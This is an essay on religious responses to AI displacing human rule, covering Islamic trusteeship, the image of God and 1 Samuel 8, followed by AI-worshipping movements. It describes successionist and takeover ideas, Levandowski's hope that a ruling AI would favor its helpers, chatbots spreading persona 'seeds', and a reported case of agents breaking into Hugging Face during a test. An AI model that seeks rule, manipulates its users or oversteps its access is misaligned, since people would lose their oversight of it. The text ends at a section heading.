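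If "khalifa" refers to human generations, humans would still be khalifa under AI rule, because people could go on having children under any government. If Ibn Taymiyya is right that God has no deputy, there is also no such role for an AI to take over, but God's commands to judge fairly and look after the weak would still apply to humans.

For Ibn Arabi, what holds the world together depends on saints rather than on who administers it. An AI could therefore run every ministry without disturbing that order, provided that people could still become saints.

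Tlili was writing about animals, but her argument implies that a woman who prayed and dealt honestly with her neighbors under an AI government would have lost nothing that counts toward her standing with God. Tlili also rejects status based on species, so she couldn't object to an AI ruler simply because it wasn't human. She could object that it doesn't worship, but she reads the Qur'an as describing a natural world that prays in ways humans can't perceive, which makes it hard to be sure what worships.

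### Can humans pass the trust to something else?

The Islamic argument against handing over rule relies more on the trust than on the word "khalifa", so most of this dispute doesn't affect it. Humans accepted the trust, and God will question them about it on the Day of Judgment. They can betray it, and 8:27 warns believers not to. But they can't pass it to something that God won't question, because then no one would be answerable for it. If a governor hands his province to an AI and a town starves, God will still question the governor about it.

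*Conscience after Code* says that AI "cannot inherit moral authority" and must remain an assistant to human agency. AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues (2026) address legal liability in *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Yaqeen Institute, an Islamic research organization. In Islamic law, only a *mukallaf*, a person whom God holds responsible, can be liable for harm, whether for causing it directly or for wrongfully setting it in motion. They therefore place all liability for what an AI does on the people who design, deploy or use it. They also refuse to compare AI to a small child or a trained dog, since that would give its makers an excuse.

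Islamic law allows extensive delegation. The Prophet sent judges to Yemen, rulers appoint governors, and anyone can appoint an agent to sell a house. If a trustee can delegate to other people, it isn't obvious why he can't delegate to an AI.

Suppose a man dies and leaves 120,000 dinars to his wife, his mother, two sons and a daughter. The Qur'an gives the wife an eighth, the mother a sixth, and the children the rest, with a son taking twice a daughter's share (4:11-12). The wife gets 15,000, the mother 20,000, each son 34,000 and the daughter 17,000. A judge can let a machine do this calculation without giving up anything. AbuTaleb and colleagues similarly allow machines to transmit settled religious rulings, which even a child can do by reading from a book.

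Now suppose the daughter says that her father had already given her the house, and her brothers call her witness a liar. Someone has to decide whom to believe. The ruler may appoint a judge to do it because the judge will also answer to God, so both of them are responsible for the decision. Delegating to an AI adds no other responsible person. If the judge signs whatever it recommends, he is still responsible for a decision he didn't make.

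Al-Mawardi, an eleventh-century jurist in Baghdad, distinguished two kinds of vizier, or minister. One only carries out orders, and al-Mawardi thought he need not be free, learned in the law or even Muslim. The other governs by his own judgment and must meet nearly all the conditions for being a ruler. The ruler must still review this vizier's decisions and correct the bad ones.

Al-Mawardi also forbade the ruler to rely on delegation while he busied himself with pleasure or worship, because trustworthy people sometimes betray a trust. He cited 38:26, in which God makes David a khalifa on the earth and tells him to judge between people in truth. By this standard, the council's budgeting software was a vizier of the first kind for two years. In the third year, the council promoted it to the second kind and dismissed the people who could have reviewed its decisions.

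Ibn Taymiyya's treatise on public office is awkward for opponents of AI. He held that a ruler who passes over the best candidate betrays the trust, and he looked for two qualities in a candidate, strength and trustworthiness. By strength he meant competence, which in a judge includes knowing what is just. If an AI became the most competent judge available, a ruler who rejected it might seem to betray the trust.

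Ibn Taymiyya traced trustworthiness to the fear of God, which an AI presumably lacks. But he knew that few people are both trustworthy and strong, so he allowed rulers to favor whichever quality an office needed more. He wanted an honest man to guard money, but preferred a brave sinner to a weak but pious man to lead an army. A supporter of AI could argue for the same exception. The opponent's best reply is that God will still judge the sinful general, but no one expects him to judge an AI.

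This reply works as long as some human could have overruled the AI. It is of little use to people born after that has become impossible. They would hold the trust as much as their ancestors did, but the Qur'an says that God doesn't burden a soul beyond its capacity (2:286), so they would presumably not be guilty of failing to govern. Under this argument, their ancestors would be guilty, but that doesn't give the descendants any way to take the power back.

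### What Muslim writers say about AI

Most recent Muslim writing on AI is about how to use it and assumes that humans will stay in charge. Engels, in *Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and Transhumanism in Islamic Thought*, finds that the most common position among jurists is to treat AI as permissible in itself and judge it by its uses, and he cites a 2025 resolution to that effect. An article in the journal of Diyanet, Türkiye's directorate of religious affairs, defends human dignity against attempts to reduce people to matter and turn them into robots. This objection concerns how people see themselves, and Diyanet's *Artificial Intelligence on the Axis of Religion* bases it on verses about how well God made humans.

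Religious authority is the only kind of rule these writers discuss in detail. Aqib Jan's *Digital Authority and Islamic Legal Reasoning* (2026) compares AI-generated fatwas, or legal opinions, with those of scholars, at a time when more Muslims are asking chatbots for guidance. AbuTaleb and colleagues would forbid AI to issue fatwas on its own. They answer the objection that teachers "program" scholars too by saying that a scholar forms an intention, can explain how he reached a ruling, and is liable for it. Esra Ukallo raised a similar question about medicine at a November 2025 conference, in a paper on whether Muslims can delegate responsibility to medical AI (NAAIMS, *54th Conference Program Booklet*, 2025).

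AbuTaleb and colleagues come closest to discussing displacement when they write about who owns the technology, but the rulers they fear are human. They warn that a handful of mostly American firms control the computing power and the models, and that Muslim societies risk a new colonial dependence unless they build their own. They are confident that developers can constrain an AI through its design, and they attribute most harm to companies that release immature systems for profit. A month after they published, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before their release.

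Yaqub Chaudhary, a visiting scholar at Cambridge, shares the fear of human power but takes a darker view of the technology. In *The Future and the Artificial* (2024), an essay for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, he compares AI engineers to Pharaoh's sorcerers. The sorcerers made ropes and staffs seem to come alive, and so helped keep in power a tyrant who claimed to be God.

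His other comparison is with the golden calf. A man called al-Samiri persuades the Israelites to melt down their gold and worship the calf he makes from it, which seems to low. Chaudhary thinks companies are melting down human art and writing to cast their models. The comparison with the gold is good, but the comparison with the calf is weaker, because the Qur'an mocks the calf for being unable to speak to its worshippers or guide them (7:148), and chatbots can do both.

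Chaudhary asks that people remain free, individually and together, to refuse AI without suffering for it, though he doesn't mention the khalifa or the trust. The woman with the lapsed disability claim didn't have that freedom. Whether people have it is a more practical test of displacement than most theologians offer.

Two other pieces fall between ethical use and displacement. *Quranic Strategies and Artificial Intelligence Innovations*, from the Islamic Human Rights Commission, a campaign group, lists relief from toil among AI's uses but also calls it "a vehicle for dominion". Critical Muslim's *The Fire of AI* does use the language of stewardship. It asks what remains of the soul when people outsource decisions that conscience once guided, a moral loss that could happen long before anyone lost power.

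Fewer writers have addressed displacement by superhuman AI itself. Assahifa's *Is Artificial Intelligence Haram?* warns of a growing consensus in technology circles that artificial creatures will replace the human race, and blames this consensus on an old Christian idea. In Al Hakam, a weekly of the Ahmadiyya movement, Olaniyi reports the warnings of the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio about superintelligence and AI agents. Tengku Sembok's *Mimicking man, reaching God?* (2026) asks whether Islamic thought allows for a superintelligent AI.

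Rezaee and colleagues report that some proponents of human-like AI predict machines will overtake people mentally and dominate them, until humans would be glad if robots kept them as pets. Opponents, who also think computers may come to surpass humans, say this prediction contradicts the verses in which God makes humans his khalifa, has the angels bow to Adam, and honors Adam's children (17:70).

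Rezaee and colleagues answer that human dignity comes from the spirit God breathed into people, so no technology can remove it. People don't feel degraded because a calculator is faster than they are at arithmetic. But the opponents had objected about both dignity and vicegerency, and this answer addresses only dignity. People could keep their dignity and still lose their office, as a deposed king does. They add that AI is ultimately a tool that serves human purposes, but it would no longer be one if the predictions about domination came true.

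In *Answering Divine Love*, Çelik (2023) returns to the angels' question about what makes humans special. He finds that older Sunni commentators answered it with knowledge and stewardship, and he expects superintelligence to take away both. Drawing on Ibn Arabi, he argues instead that humans are distinctive in how fully they can respond to God's love, partly through their fragility and by imitating divine virtues that defy logic. He thinks AI already responds to God's love in part and could one day do so as well as humans can, though it would have to improve considerably first.

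## Whether humans who no longer rule still bear God's image

Çelik looked for something distinctive in humans that would remain once AI surpassed them in knowledge and stewardship. Christian theologians have the same difficulty with the image of God, especially on the functional reading, which supports a short argument:

1. To bear God's image is to rule creation on God's behalf.
2. Superhuman AI comes to rule creation, and humans stop ruling it.
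3. Therefore humans no longer bear God's image.

Some would add that AI then bears the image instead. This assumes that the AI would rule on God's behalf. It could rule the earth without doing so, in which case humans might lose the image without anything else gaining it.

In Genesis 9:6, God forbids murder because he made humans in his image. If humans lost that image when they stopped ruling, this reason for not killing them would no longer apply.

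### Dorobantu's two problems

Dorobantu, who teaches theology and AI in Amsterdam, played the board game Go seriously for much of his life. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat one of the best players in history, decades earlier than he had expected. The news shook him because Go masters explain their moves in terms of beauty and harmony as much as calculation.

In Dorobantu's account, theologians have already had to reinterpret God's image once. For centuries most of them located it in the intellect. After Darwin it became clear that other animals share many human mental abilities, so theologians turned to the functional and relational readings, which he considers better anyway. Human-level AI would challenge both.

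The functional reading is easy to hold while humans are the most capable creatures on earth, because their dominion then looks like evidence of a special calling. Dorobantu asks whether machines that became better at ruling would also be better representatives of God, and so perhaps better images of him. He takes from Bostrom the idea that a superintelligence might be an oracle that answers questions, a genie that carries out commands, or a sovereign that governs with an open-ended mandate, and only the sovereign threatens the functional reading.

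Dorobantu answers that God's charge to humans goes beyond administration. He draws on the Romanian Orthodox theologian Dumitru Stăniloae, who thought humans have a priestly calling to raise the world to God, so that they and God can meet through it. An AI might manage forests and fisheries better than people do, but that would not fulfill this calling. Filling the universe with machine intelligence, as the futurists Ray Kurzweil and James Lovelock hope, would not fulfill it either. Dorobantu replies to them that information isn't spirit, and that the process would have no purpose without God's love for his creation.

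This answer preserves the functional reading by giving up most of what people ordinarily mean by ruling. It may also give up too much for Stăniloae. A priest can offer bread he didn't bake, so people could presumably give thanks for a world they don't run. But the passage Dorobantu quotes is about humanity's "free work" in the world, and if an AI made every important decision, people would have little such work to offer. The answer is more plausible if the AI lets people keep running their farms and workshops.

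The relational reading also has a problem, because machines might form relationships. Dorobantu doubts that they would form the human kind. People seek each other out because they are incomplete, mortal and easily hurt, whereas an AI with backups on several computers risks very little. He also expects a purely rational being to avoid anything as unreasonable as falling in love. He argues that because God became vulnerable in Christ, humans resemble God when they are loving and vulnerable, "not when we are mighty and unbreakable".

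Dorobantu took a similar approach in an earlier paper, *Human-Level, but Non-Humanlike* (2022), which uses the tasks AI struggles with to help choose between readings of God's image. The list of such tasks keeps getting shorter, which weakens the method. When he wrote, no program had passed Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for human in conversation, but chatbots have since passed versions of it.

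### What he wrote later

Dorobantu's *A for Artificial, but Also Alien* (2024) makes his earlier answer harder to maintain, though it doesn't return to the image of God. He asks what virtues a conscious AI might have. His list includes empathy with huge numbers of beings at once, almost endless patience, and unwavering adherence to principle. He notes that monotheists attribute most of these qualities to God.

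If bearing God's image meant resembling him, a superhuman AI that showed patience and empathy would have a fair claim to it. Dorobantu can partly answer that claim, since he finds these virtues a little hollow in an AI. Patience takes no effort for a mind that feels no urge to hurry, and empathy is eerie in something that has never been hurt.

Another virtue on the list is that an AI might keep old promises even after its improved understanding gave it no reason to. Dorobantu says this puts relationship ahead of rationality, and he compares it to God's covenant with Israel. This virtue is more awkward for him because in 2022 he thought AI too rational to act that way.

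In 2022 he warned against declaring that machines could never be genuine selves, and in 2024 he put the burden of proof on people who say AI could never be conscious. His book on AI and the image of God was forthcoming at the time.

### Keeping the title

A simpler reply, already made about angels, is that nobody loses an office just because someone more capable arrives. A county judge keeps her seat when a better lawyer moves to town. This reply rests on Dorobantu's claim that the functional reading depends on God's election of humans, not on their mental capacity.

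But the argument's second premise is that humans stop ruling and AI rules instead, which is worse than being outclassed. Suppose the lawyer begins to hear all the judge's cases, and everyone obeys his rulings. The judge is then like a deposed king such as James II, who fled England in 1688 and still called himself its king until he died in France in 1701. He had a court and loyal supporters, but he couldn't pass a law.

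If the image consists in ruling, displaced humans would have lost it, and James's example does not help. The reply succeeds only if the image consists in having been *appointed* to rule. The text allows this small change to the functional reading. Some translations of Genesis 1:26 have God make humans in his image "so that they may rule", which makes ruling the purpose of the image rather than its content.

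Humans who believed that God's appointment of them to rule still held would have a reason to try to retake power, as James II did when he landed in Ireland with French troops. But the appointment alone wouldn't settle whether they should try if the AI governed well and the attempt would get people killed.

### Relationship and Christ

The relational reading protects displaced humans better than a title does, because no government can end a relationship that God maintains. In a passage quoted by Amo Usanos and Farrugia (2026) in *Technology and Theology, as Artificial Intelligence Comes of Age*, the theologian Ted Peters says that humans bear the image because God has promised them an everlasting relationship, not because of reason, freedom or virtue.

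Peters accepts that if the image of God rests on God's promise, nothing innate distinguishes humans from artificial creatures. God could make the same promise to an AI. Dorobantu's emphasis on vulnerability gives a stronger reason for denying that AI bears the image, but whether an AI is vulnerable depends on how it is built, and someone could build one with no backups.

The relational reading also removes one objection to displacement, since people could lose every kind of power and still bear God's image. Dorobantu still objects to displacement on other grounds. He imagines people living as the pets of a superintelligence that feeds them and solves their problems, and he thinks freedom is worth more than that comfort. This objection is about what makes a good life, so it would hold even if displacement posed no threat to the image.

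Christians can also reply that the New Testament calls Christ the image of God (2 Corinthians 4:4, Colossians 1:15). Jiménez-Rodríguez (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Instrument, Imago Dei or Figura Hominis?*, explains that on this view God creates the whole human person in his image, but only Christ has it fully, and other people grow into it with the help of grace. Christ remains their model whether humans succeed or fail at running the world. Jesus held no public office, and a Roman governor had him executed, so it would be odd for a Christian to say that people without power can't be like God.

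This reply also deals with the empty throne. If Christ is human and reigns, as Hebrews 2 claims, then a human still holds the office whatever happens on earth. Jews, who read the same chapter of Genesis, can't use that answer. The reply also raises a problem for Christians, because people who grow into the image presumably bear it to different degrees, while the ban on murder protects everyone equally. Jiménez-Rodríguez can answer that the ban depends on how God created people, not on how far they have progressed.

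He doesn't think AI could join them in growing. It can improve its own algorithms, but he doesn't see an inner desire to grow behind that. He also cites Irenaeus, the second-century bishop who connected the image with human flesh because Christ took flesh.

### People who never ruled

A newborn rules nothing, yet Jews and Christians generally hold that she bears God's image, and Genesis 9:6 protects her as much as it protects a king. One explanation is that she will rule when she grows up. But some babies die within days, and some people have disabilities so severe that they will never manage anything. This explanation implies that they lack the image, which few theologians would accept.

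Enslaved people are a different case, because they are able to rule but others prevent them. An enslaved man might direct an ox all day and have no say over the field, the ox or himself. Abolitionists appealed to the image of God on their behalf, which would have made no sense if slavery had canceled the image.

Genesis 1 may come from people in a comparable position. Amo Usanos and Farrugia date the shaping of the chapter to around the time of the Babylonian captivity. If they are right, some of the first people to hear that God had made them to rule the earth did not govern themselves, and neither did the probable first readers of the Babel story. The captives still had some dominion, since they could keep animals such as goats.

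Mass displacement raises a further problem only if a baby bears God's image because she belongs to a species that rules, with adults ruling for her. Henry VI became king of England at eight months old, and a council governed in his name until he could take over. If AI displaced everyone, no adults would be ruling for the baby. She would lose the image along with them, although nothing about her had changed.

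On the other accounts, displacement raises few new problems. If the image is an appointment, a relationship or a gift in Christ, a displaced adult is no more at risk of losing it than a baby, who also does not rule.

The comparison with slavery understates the responsibility some displaced humans would bear. Slaves don't give their freedom away, but a society might hand its decisions to AI because it found deciding tiresome. In Genesis, Esau similarly sells his birthright for a bowl of stew and doesn't get it back. But God's image seems harder to lose than a birthright. Adam and Eve disobeyed God and their descendants filled the earth with violence, yet God still appealed to the image after the flood.

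### Was the functional reading wrong?

Someone could accept the logic of the original argument and use it to reject the premise. Matalon's University of Chicago master's thesis, *Can Robots go to Heaven?* (2021), points out that if a claim of human superiority rests on a single property, a machine with that property would refute it. Applied to rule, the reasoning would be that an AI could take over ruling but could not take the image from a newborn, so the image can't consist in ruling.

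The reasoning is valid, but it needs a reason to think the image can't be lost, other than the wish that it were so. The baby and Genesis 9:6 provide one, and they count against the functional reading whether or not AI ever displaces humans from rule.

Middleton's case for the functional reading rests mostly on what "image" meant in the ancient Near East, and the reading's unwelcome implications in the age of AI are not evidence about that meaning. Even if the word refers to a royal office, as he argues, people could hold that office before, after and without exercising it. The objection from AI displacement refutes only the crude version of the functional reading, in which people bear the image for exactly as long as they rule.

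Theologians may keep redefining the image of God as whatever the latest rival lacks. They stopped locating it in reason when animals turned out to have some, and they may stop locating it in rule when machines get better at ruling. According to Amo Usanos and Farrugia, Dorobantu warned in another 2022 text that the substantive, functional and relational readings could all become a "theology of the gaps", and he described a fourth, in which the image lies in humanity's future with God. No AI could refute that fourth reading, though it is hard to think of anything else that could.

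Amo Usanos and Farrugia would prefer theologians to stop looking for a definition of God's image. Xu (2026), in *The Imago Dei*, connects the image with the stories of God's dealings with humans and of how people treat one another. Those stories could continue even if humans no longer ruled.

### Sharing the image

Some theologians are open to AI bearing God's image too. Jiménez-Rodríguez reports that Braden Molhoek would extend the image to artificial general intelligence because such a machine could create things, as God and humans do. Noreen Herzfeld at first denied that AI could be in God's image, then proposed widening the idea to include other members of the "cognitive family". Neither proposal requires humans to lose the image. Jiménez-Rodríguez rejects both, arguing that only God can make something in his own image, and prefers to call AI a *figura hominis*, a figure of the human.

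Others connect AI with God's reason. According to Jiménez-Rodríguez, Ryan Haecker thinks God creates through nature, spirits and now AI, which people make in their own image as God made them in his. Primeau (2026) is more guarded in *Logos-Like Machines*. He believes the human mind reflects the Logos, the divine reason Christians identify with Christ, and that AI is a "superficially convincing imitation" of that mind. He welcomes AI in principle because he thinks creatures made by a creator ought to be inventive.

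Primeau also says that God charged humans with displaying this reason by governing and cultivating the cosmos. On his account, then, AI reflects well on humans while they govern, but an AI that governed in their place would take over the work for which God gave them reason.

Kawuki Mukasa, a retired priest writing in The Anglican, welcomes the end of human supremacy as a correction. He compares artificial general intelligence to Copernicus's discovery that the earth goes around the sun. Humans would no longer rank highest, and he hopes they would come to see themselves as one kind of mind among several that God cares about. He warns that dismissing a self-aware AI because it isn't human would repeat the exclusions of colonialism and slavery.

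That is a fair warning about how people might treat AI, but it doesn't justify AI rule over people. Copernicus moved the earth from the center of the cosmos, but this didn't give anything else authority over humans. Colonial governments commonly justified themselves by claiming to know better than the people they governed, and that claim might be true of a superhuman AI. Mukasa would presumably want the people under such a government to have a say in it, as he wants for other minds.

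## Way of the Future and other movements that welcome rule by AI

Mukasa hoped that humans would come to see themselves as one kind of mind among several, but Anthony Levandowski expected a machine to end up in charge. Levandowski, an engineer who helped develop Google's self-driving cars, founded a church called Way of the Future to prepare for this. It is the best-known attempt at a religion of AI. Its records show hardly any religious activity, but few people have been willing to say as openly as Levandowski did that control of the planet should pass from humans to something smarter.

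### A church with a dean and no services

Levandowski filed the church's articles of incorporation in 2015. The University of Chicago Divinity School quotes their purpose, to "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence" and to improve society by understanding and worshipping it. Epstein adds in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* that Levandowski completed all the paperwork to register the organization as a church with the IRS, the US tax agency. The public learned about the church only in September 2017, when the magazine Wired found the filings.

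That November Levandowski explained his theology to Wired, in an interview that Patheos' *The Church of Artificial Intelligence Develops Its Theology* (2017) quotes at length. He was the church's dean, could appoint its board, and was writing a scripture called The Manual. He reasoned that humans run the planet because they are smarter than other animals, so control will pass to anything much smarter than they are. He wanted this "Transition" to be peaceful and the new ruler to know "who helped it get along". He hoped it would treat humans as beloved elders and say that they "should still have rights, even though I'm in charge". He hinted at the alternative by noting that people feed and groom their pets but are less generous to an animal that bites.

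The church's website was milder. HillFaith's *Artificial Intelligence Church Founder Removes God From His Driver-less Cars Vision* quotes the site's promise of a "peaceful and respectful transition" from rule by people to rule by people and machines together, though the machines would have a path to taking charge. By the summer of 2019, the site no longer mentioned God.

The church did much less than the interview might suggest. In *All Hail The Godbot*, Brean (2017) found no building, worshippers, doctrine, scripture or rituals. Siviq, a database of nonprofit filings, reproduces the church's 2015 tax return, which reports no money and no charitable activities. The return lists three unpaid officers, with Levandowski working five hours a week and the others three. An accountant signed it on 30 October 2017. Four weeks earlier, Forbes had reported that one of the officers, the Uber executive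 Lior Ron, said he had not known about his role in the church.

The church later acquired some money but seems to have left it alone. In 2019 it held $175,172, took in one dollar and spent nothing. It formally dissolved at the end of 2020, according to Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021). Graziosi (2021), in *Alexander Levandowski* (the headline misstates his first name), reports that Levandowski gave the $175,172 to the legal defense fund of the NAACP, the American civil rights organization, after the protests over the killing of George Floyd.

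Levandowski announced the church's revival in November 2023. He told Bloomberg that "a couple thousand people" were already trying to build a spiritual connection with AI. Business Insider's *Former Google engineer and Trump pardonee Anthony Levandowski relaunches his AI church* (2023) and Religion Watch's *On/File* (2023) both repeat this figure without other evidence. He still thought that AI might guide people as God would. But he also wanted the church to help someone in rural America understand AI and influence how companies build it, which would give humans more control over it.

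It is unclear whether the revived church is still active in 2026. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), a paper on how humans could lose control of AI, mentions only the original 2015 church and says that some of these religions may not have lasted long.

### Worship, obedience and succession

Way of the Future, Levandowski's church, combined attitudes toward AI that people can hold separately. People *worship* an AI if they treat it as divine, *obey* it if they let it decide what they do, and believe in *succession* if they think AI should take over from humanity. The church promised worship and looked forward to succession, but its members could hardly obey the AI they were waiting for, because it did not exist.

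Hugo de Garis, a researcher who tried to build artificial brains, gave an earlier and harsher account of succession in *The Artilect War* (2005). He predicted that humanity would split over whether to build "artilects", machines vastly more intelligent than people. He called the supporters Cosmists and the opponents Terrans, and expected a war between them that would kill billions. Cosmists regard building godlike minds as humanity's greatest task, and they accept some risk that the artilects will exterminate humanity. Their position doesn't require the artilects to govern people well or take any interest in them. De Garis leaned toward the Cosmists, with misgivings.

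Present-day "successionists" are often gentler. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites the writer Daniel Faggella, who opposes human torment and destruction but remains open to a digital species replacing humanity. Faggella looks for a "worthy successor", an intelligence so valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life. The paper warns that an ideology that calls on humanity to give up the power to set its own goals could soon attract a following.

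The Turing Church is religious but has little to do with who governs. Its founder, the Italian writer and former physicist Giulio Prisco, hopes that humans will go to the stars and "find Gods, build Gods, become Gods", and that future science will resurrect the dead. Humans who became gods would not have been displaced. Theta Noir, an artists' collective, comes closer to worshipping a machine. It makes music and ceremonies for a coming superintelligence that it calls MENA and expects to be kind, though it is hard to tell how much of this is devotion and how much is performance.

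People are more likely to obey an AI that already exists, as some chatbot users did in 2025. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez looked through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts belonging to people whose chatbots had adopted mystical personas preoccupied with spirals. Users published the personas' manifestos and shared "seeds", prompts meant to produce a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez thinks most of these users take "Spiralism" at least somewhat seriously and feel hopeful about it. Lopez tried to write that most cases were harmless but could not do so honestly.

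These users took direction from an actual AI, which the dean of Way of the Future never could. Public posts can't show how common this is, because people who quietly closed the chat didn't post about it. The word "parasitic" also needs some caution. *Persona Parasitology*, a later essay, notes that people had mostly used the comparison to parasites as a description, and asks what predictions would follow from it.

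*Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan, 2026) describes people whose chatbots encouraged their delusions, which often included the belief that the AI was conscious, all-knowing or all-powerful. Some of these people had no recorded history of severe mental illness. The paper suggests that something milder may be happening to many others. People who constantly hear serious talk about machine minds may find it easier to let a chatbot decide what is true. If so, a society could hand over much of its judgment to chatbots in private conversations, without anyone founding a movement or holding a vote.

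The anthropologist Beth Singler found religious language about AI among people who belonged to no movement. For *"Blessed by the algorithm"* (2020), she studied tweets in which people used that phrase to describe their luck with automated systems. Some had written a post that spread widely, others had received good jobs from a gig-work app, and one had an empty row on a long flight. Singler takes the tweets as a sign that people think about AI in implicitly religious ways, and as evidence against the theory that technology makes societies secular.

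Her data can't support a much stronger claim. A search for a phrase finds only the people who use it, and readers can seldom tell from a tweet whether its author is joking, as the passenger with the empty row presumably was. The gig workers are more interesting because an algorithm really does govern them in one matter, by deciding what work they get. They call it a blessing when the decision goes their way, but most of them probably obey the app every day without worshipping it.

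### The case for a better ruler

If humans rule only because they are smartest, as Levandowski's argument for welcoming AI rule assumes, any cleverer group of humans could claim to rule the rest. The best argument begins instead with Dorobantu's point that an AI might look after creation better than humans have. Way of the Future also hoped, in a statement that Graziosi quotes, that machines would take care of the planet "in a way we seem not to be able to". An AI might also know far more than any government and want nothing for itself, so it would have no motive to enrich itself or favor relatives. If such a ruler were available, people who insisted on keeping power would be putting their own status above the welfare of everyone they governed, which Christians have long called pride.

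Theologians can't dismiss this argument easily. Many of them believe that angels guide humans, so they can't consistently say that following a wiser creature is shameful in itself. Humans are also poor judges of whether they should stay in charge, because they have a stake in the answer.

But the charge of pride assumes that ruling the earth is above humanity's proper place. If God gave humans that role, keeping it is not proud, and ruling badly is a reason to rule better. A selfish father ought to reform, not simply give his children to a kinder neighbor. Some fathers are so bad that a court takes their children away, and a supporter of AI rule could say that humanity is like them. But the court would still have to make that decision, and the father could not settle it by wishing to be free of his children.

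Levandowski's version also undermines the claim that the new ruler would be unselfish, because he expected it to favor the people who had helped it to power, as human rulers generally do. Worshipping it in the hope of becoming a pet would then be a kind of bribe. If the AI were as fair as the stronger argument for AI rule requires, it would treat the church's members and their opponents alike, and nobody would gain by joining.

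In his Patheos commentary on the interview, Gene Veith called the church a high-tech form of animism, in which people make a god and then fear it. He wrote that such gods can't love, be righteous or save. This is a good objection to worshipping an AI, but it doesn't refute the argument that an AI would be a better ruler, because people can want a competent administrator without thinking it is God. Whether an AI could be righteous enough to govern is a separate question.

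### Israel asks for a king

In 1 Samuel 8, the Israelites, who have no king, knowingly ask for one who will take a great deal from them. The prophet Samuel has long led them as a judge, but he is old, and the sons he has appointed to succeed him take bribes. The elders ask him for a king, as the other nations have. Samuel is displeased, but God tells him to do what they ask and explains that they are rejecting God as their king, not rejecting Samuel.

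God also has Samuel warn them that a king will take their sons for his army and their daughters to cook and bake for him. He will give their best fields and vineyards to his officials, and take a tenth of their grain and flocks. They will become his slaves, and when they cry out because of the king they have chosen, God will not answer. The people still say they want a king to judge them, lead them and fight their battles.

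There is no settled way of applying 1 Samuel 8 to AI, so the comparison rests on the text itself. The elders' complaint resembles the movements' argument, and it is justified, because Samuel's sons are corrupt and God never denies it. The elders want more honest government, and they accept a king after Samuel warns them what he will take from them. God still treats the request as a rejection of his own rule.

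Jewish readers have disagreed about what was wrong with Israel's request for a king. In the Talmud (Sanhedrin 20b), Rabbi Judah says appointing a king was one of the commandments Israel had to fulfill after entering the land, while Rabbi Nehorai thinks God gave the law about kings only in response to the people's grumbling. Rabbi Eliezer thinks the elders were right to ask for someone to judge them, but the ignorant spoiled the request by wanting to be like other nations. Maimonides agrees with Judah that appointing a king was a commandment, but thinks the people asked for the wrong reason, because they were tired of Samuel. If Eliezer or Maimonides is right, a people could ask for the same ruler with better motives and do nothing wrong.

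Political writers have also used the chapter for opposite purposes. In *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes cited its account of the king's powers to show how much obedience subjects owe a sovereign, while Thomas Paine quoted the chapter in *Common Sense* as God's protest against monarchy.

The law about kings in Deuteronomy 17 is harder to reconcile with rule by AI than anything Samuel says. Israel may have a king, but God must choose him, and he must be an Israelite, not a foreigner. He must not amass horses, wives or gold, and he must keep a copy of the law and read it all his life, so that he does not think himself better than his brothers. An AI could keep most of these rules more reliably than Solomon did, but it could not be one of the people. The writers had foreign kings in mind, so the law does not prohibit machines, but they evidently wanted a ruler who shared the life of the people he ruled.

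In 1 Samuel, God is the Israelites' king, so choosing another king means replacing him. Humans who handed the earth to an AI would instead be abdicating their own office, and might go on honoring God as before. The charge of rejecting God would apply only if they sought from the AI what they ought to seek from him. Levandowski invited people to do that. He told Wired that other religions look to something nobody can see or control, but "this time you will be able to talk to God, literally".

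### Whether consent is enough

In 1 Samuel, the Israelites do wrong in asking for a king, but the king they get is legitimate. God grants their request and chooses Saul. Later, when Saul is hunting David, David twice refuses to kill him because he is the Lord's anointed. The story counts against the idea that a human decision to hand the earth to an AI would necessarily be void. But Saul became king because God chose him, and the elders' request alone could not have made him king. Even if people voted for an AI, it would have no prophet like Samuel to anoint it on God's behalf.

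Someone who doesn't believe in the anointing may think the vote is enough. Suppose a country of 40 million voters debates for two years whether to let an AI govern, then holds a fair referendum in which 70 percent vote yes. The 12 million who voted no are governed by the AI too. Losing voters in a democracy usually accept the result because they may win the next election, so it matters a great deal whether there will be one.

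If voters can dismiss and replace the AI, it is an unusually powerful official and humans still rule. If they can't, only those who voted yes have consented. Forty years later, most of the adults living under the AI would have been children at the time of the vote, or not yet born. Consent is therefore a less convincing justification for displacement than for arrangements that stop short of it.

Every generation inherits borders, debts and constitutions it never chose, as supporters could point out, but it can usually change them, as Israel's descendants did. Solomon conscripted laborers by the thousand, much as Samuel had warned. When he died, the northern tribes asked his son Rehoboam to lighten the load. Rehoboam refused, so they stoned the official in charge of forced labor and chose a different king. They could do this because a king needs his subjects to farm and fight for him. An AI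 that ran its own factories and defenses would lose very little if its subjects left.

The Israelites were also better informed than voters in a referendum on AI could be. Samuel could list the harms a king would bring because the neighboring peoples had kings, but nobody has lived in a country governed by an AI. Levandowski told Wired that "the idea needs to spread before the technology". Spreading the idea first might make the transition calmer, but it would mean asking people to accept AI rule when they knew least about it.

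John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that people can't validly sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to abolish it. A benevolent AI government need not be slavery, and its subjects might be free to do nearly everything they do now. But they could not choose another government, and the people who gave up that freedom would have given it up for later generations too.

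Some generations before Samuel, the Israelites made a similar offer to Gideon, who had just shown his ability by defeating their enemies. They asked him to rule over them, and his son and grandson after him. He refused and told them that the Lord would rule over them. He then collected their gold earrings and made an object that they ended up worshipping. An AI as wise and unselfish as these movements hope for might also refuse to rule, and its admirers would then have to decide whether to accept its refusal.

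## Christian campaigns over superintelligence and Peter Thiel's Antichrist lectures

Levandowski hoped to get people used to the idea of rule by AI before anyone could build a machine capable of it. Since 2025, some church leaders have campaigned to stop companies from building an AI that nobody could control. The investor Peter Thiel also argues from the Bible, but he thinks people who campaign against AI are helping the Antichrist to power, because a government strong enough to stop dangerous technology everywhere would be the Antichrist's.

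### A letter to Trump and a call for a ban

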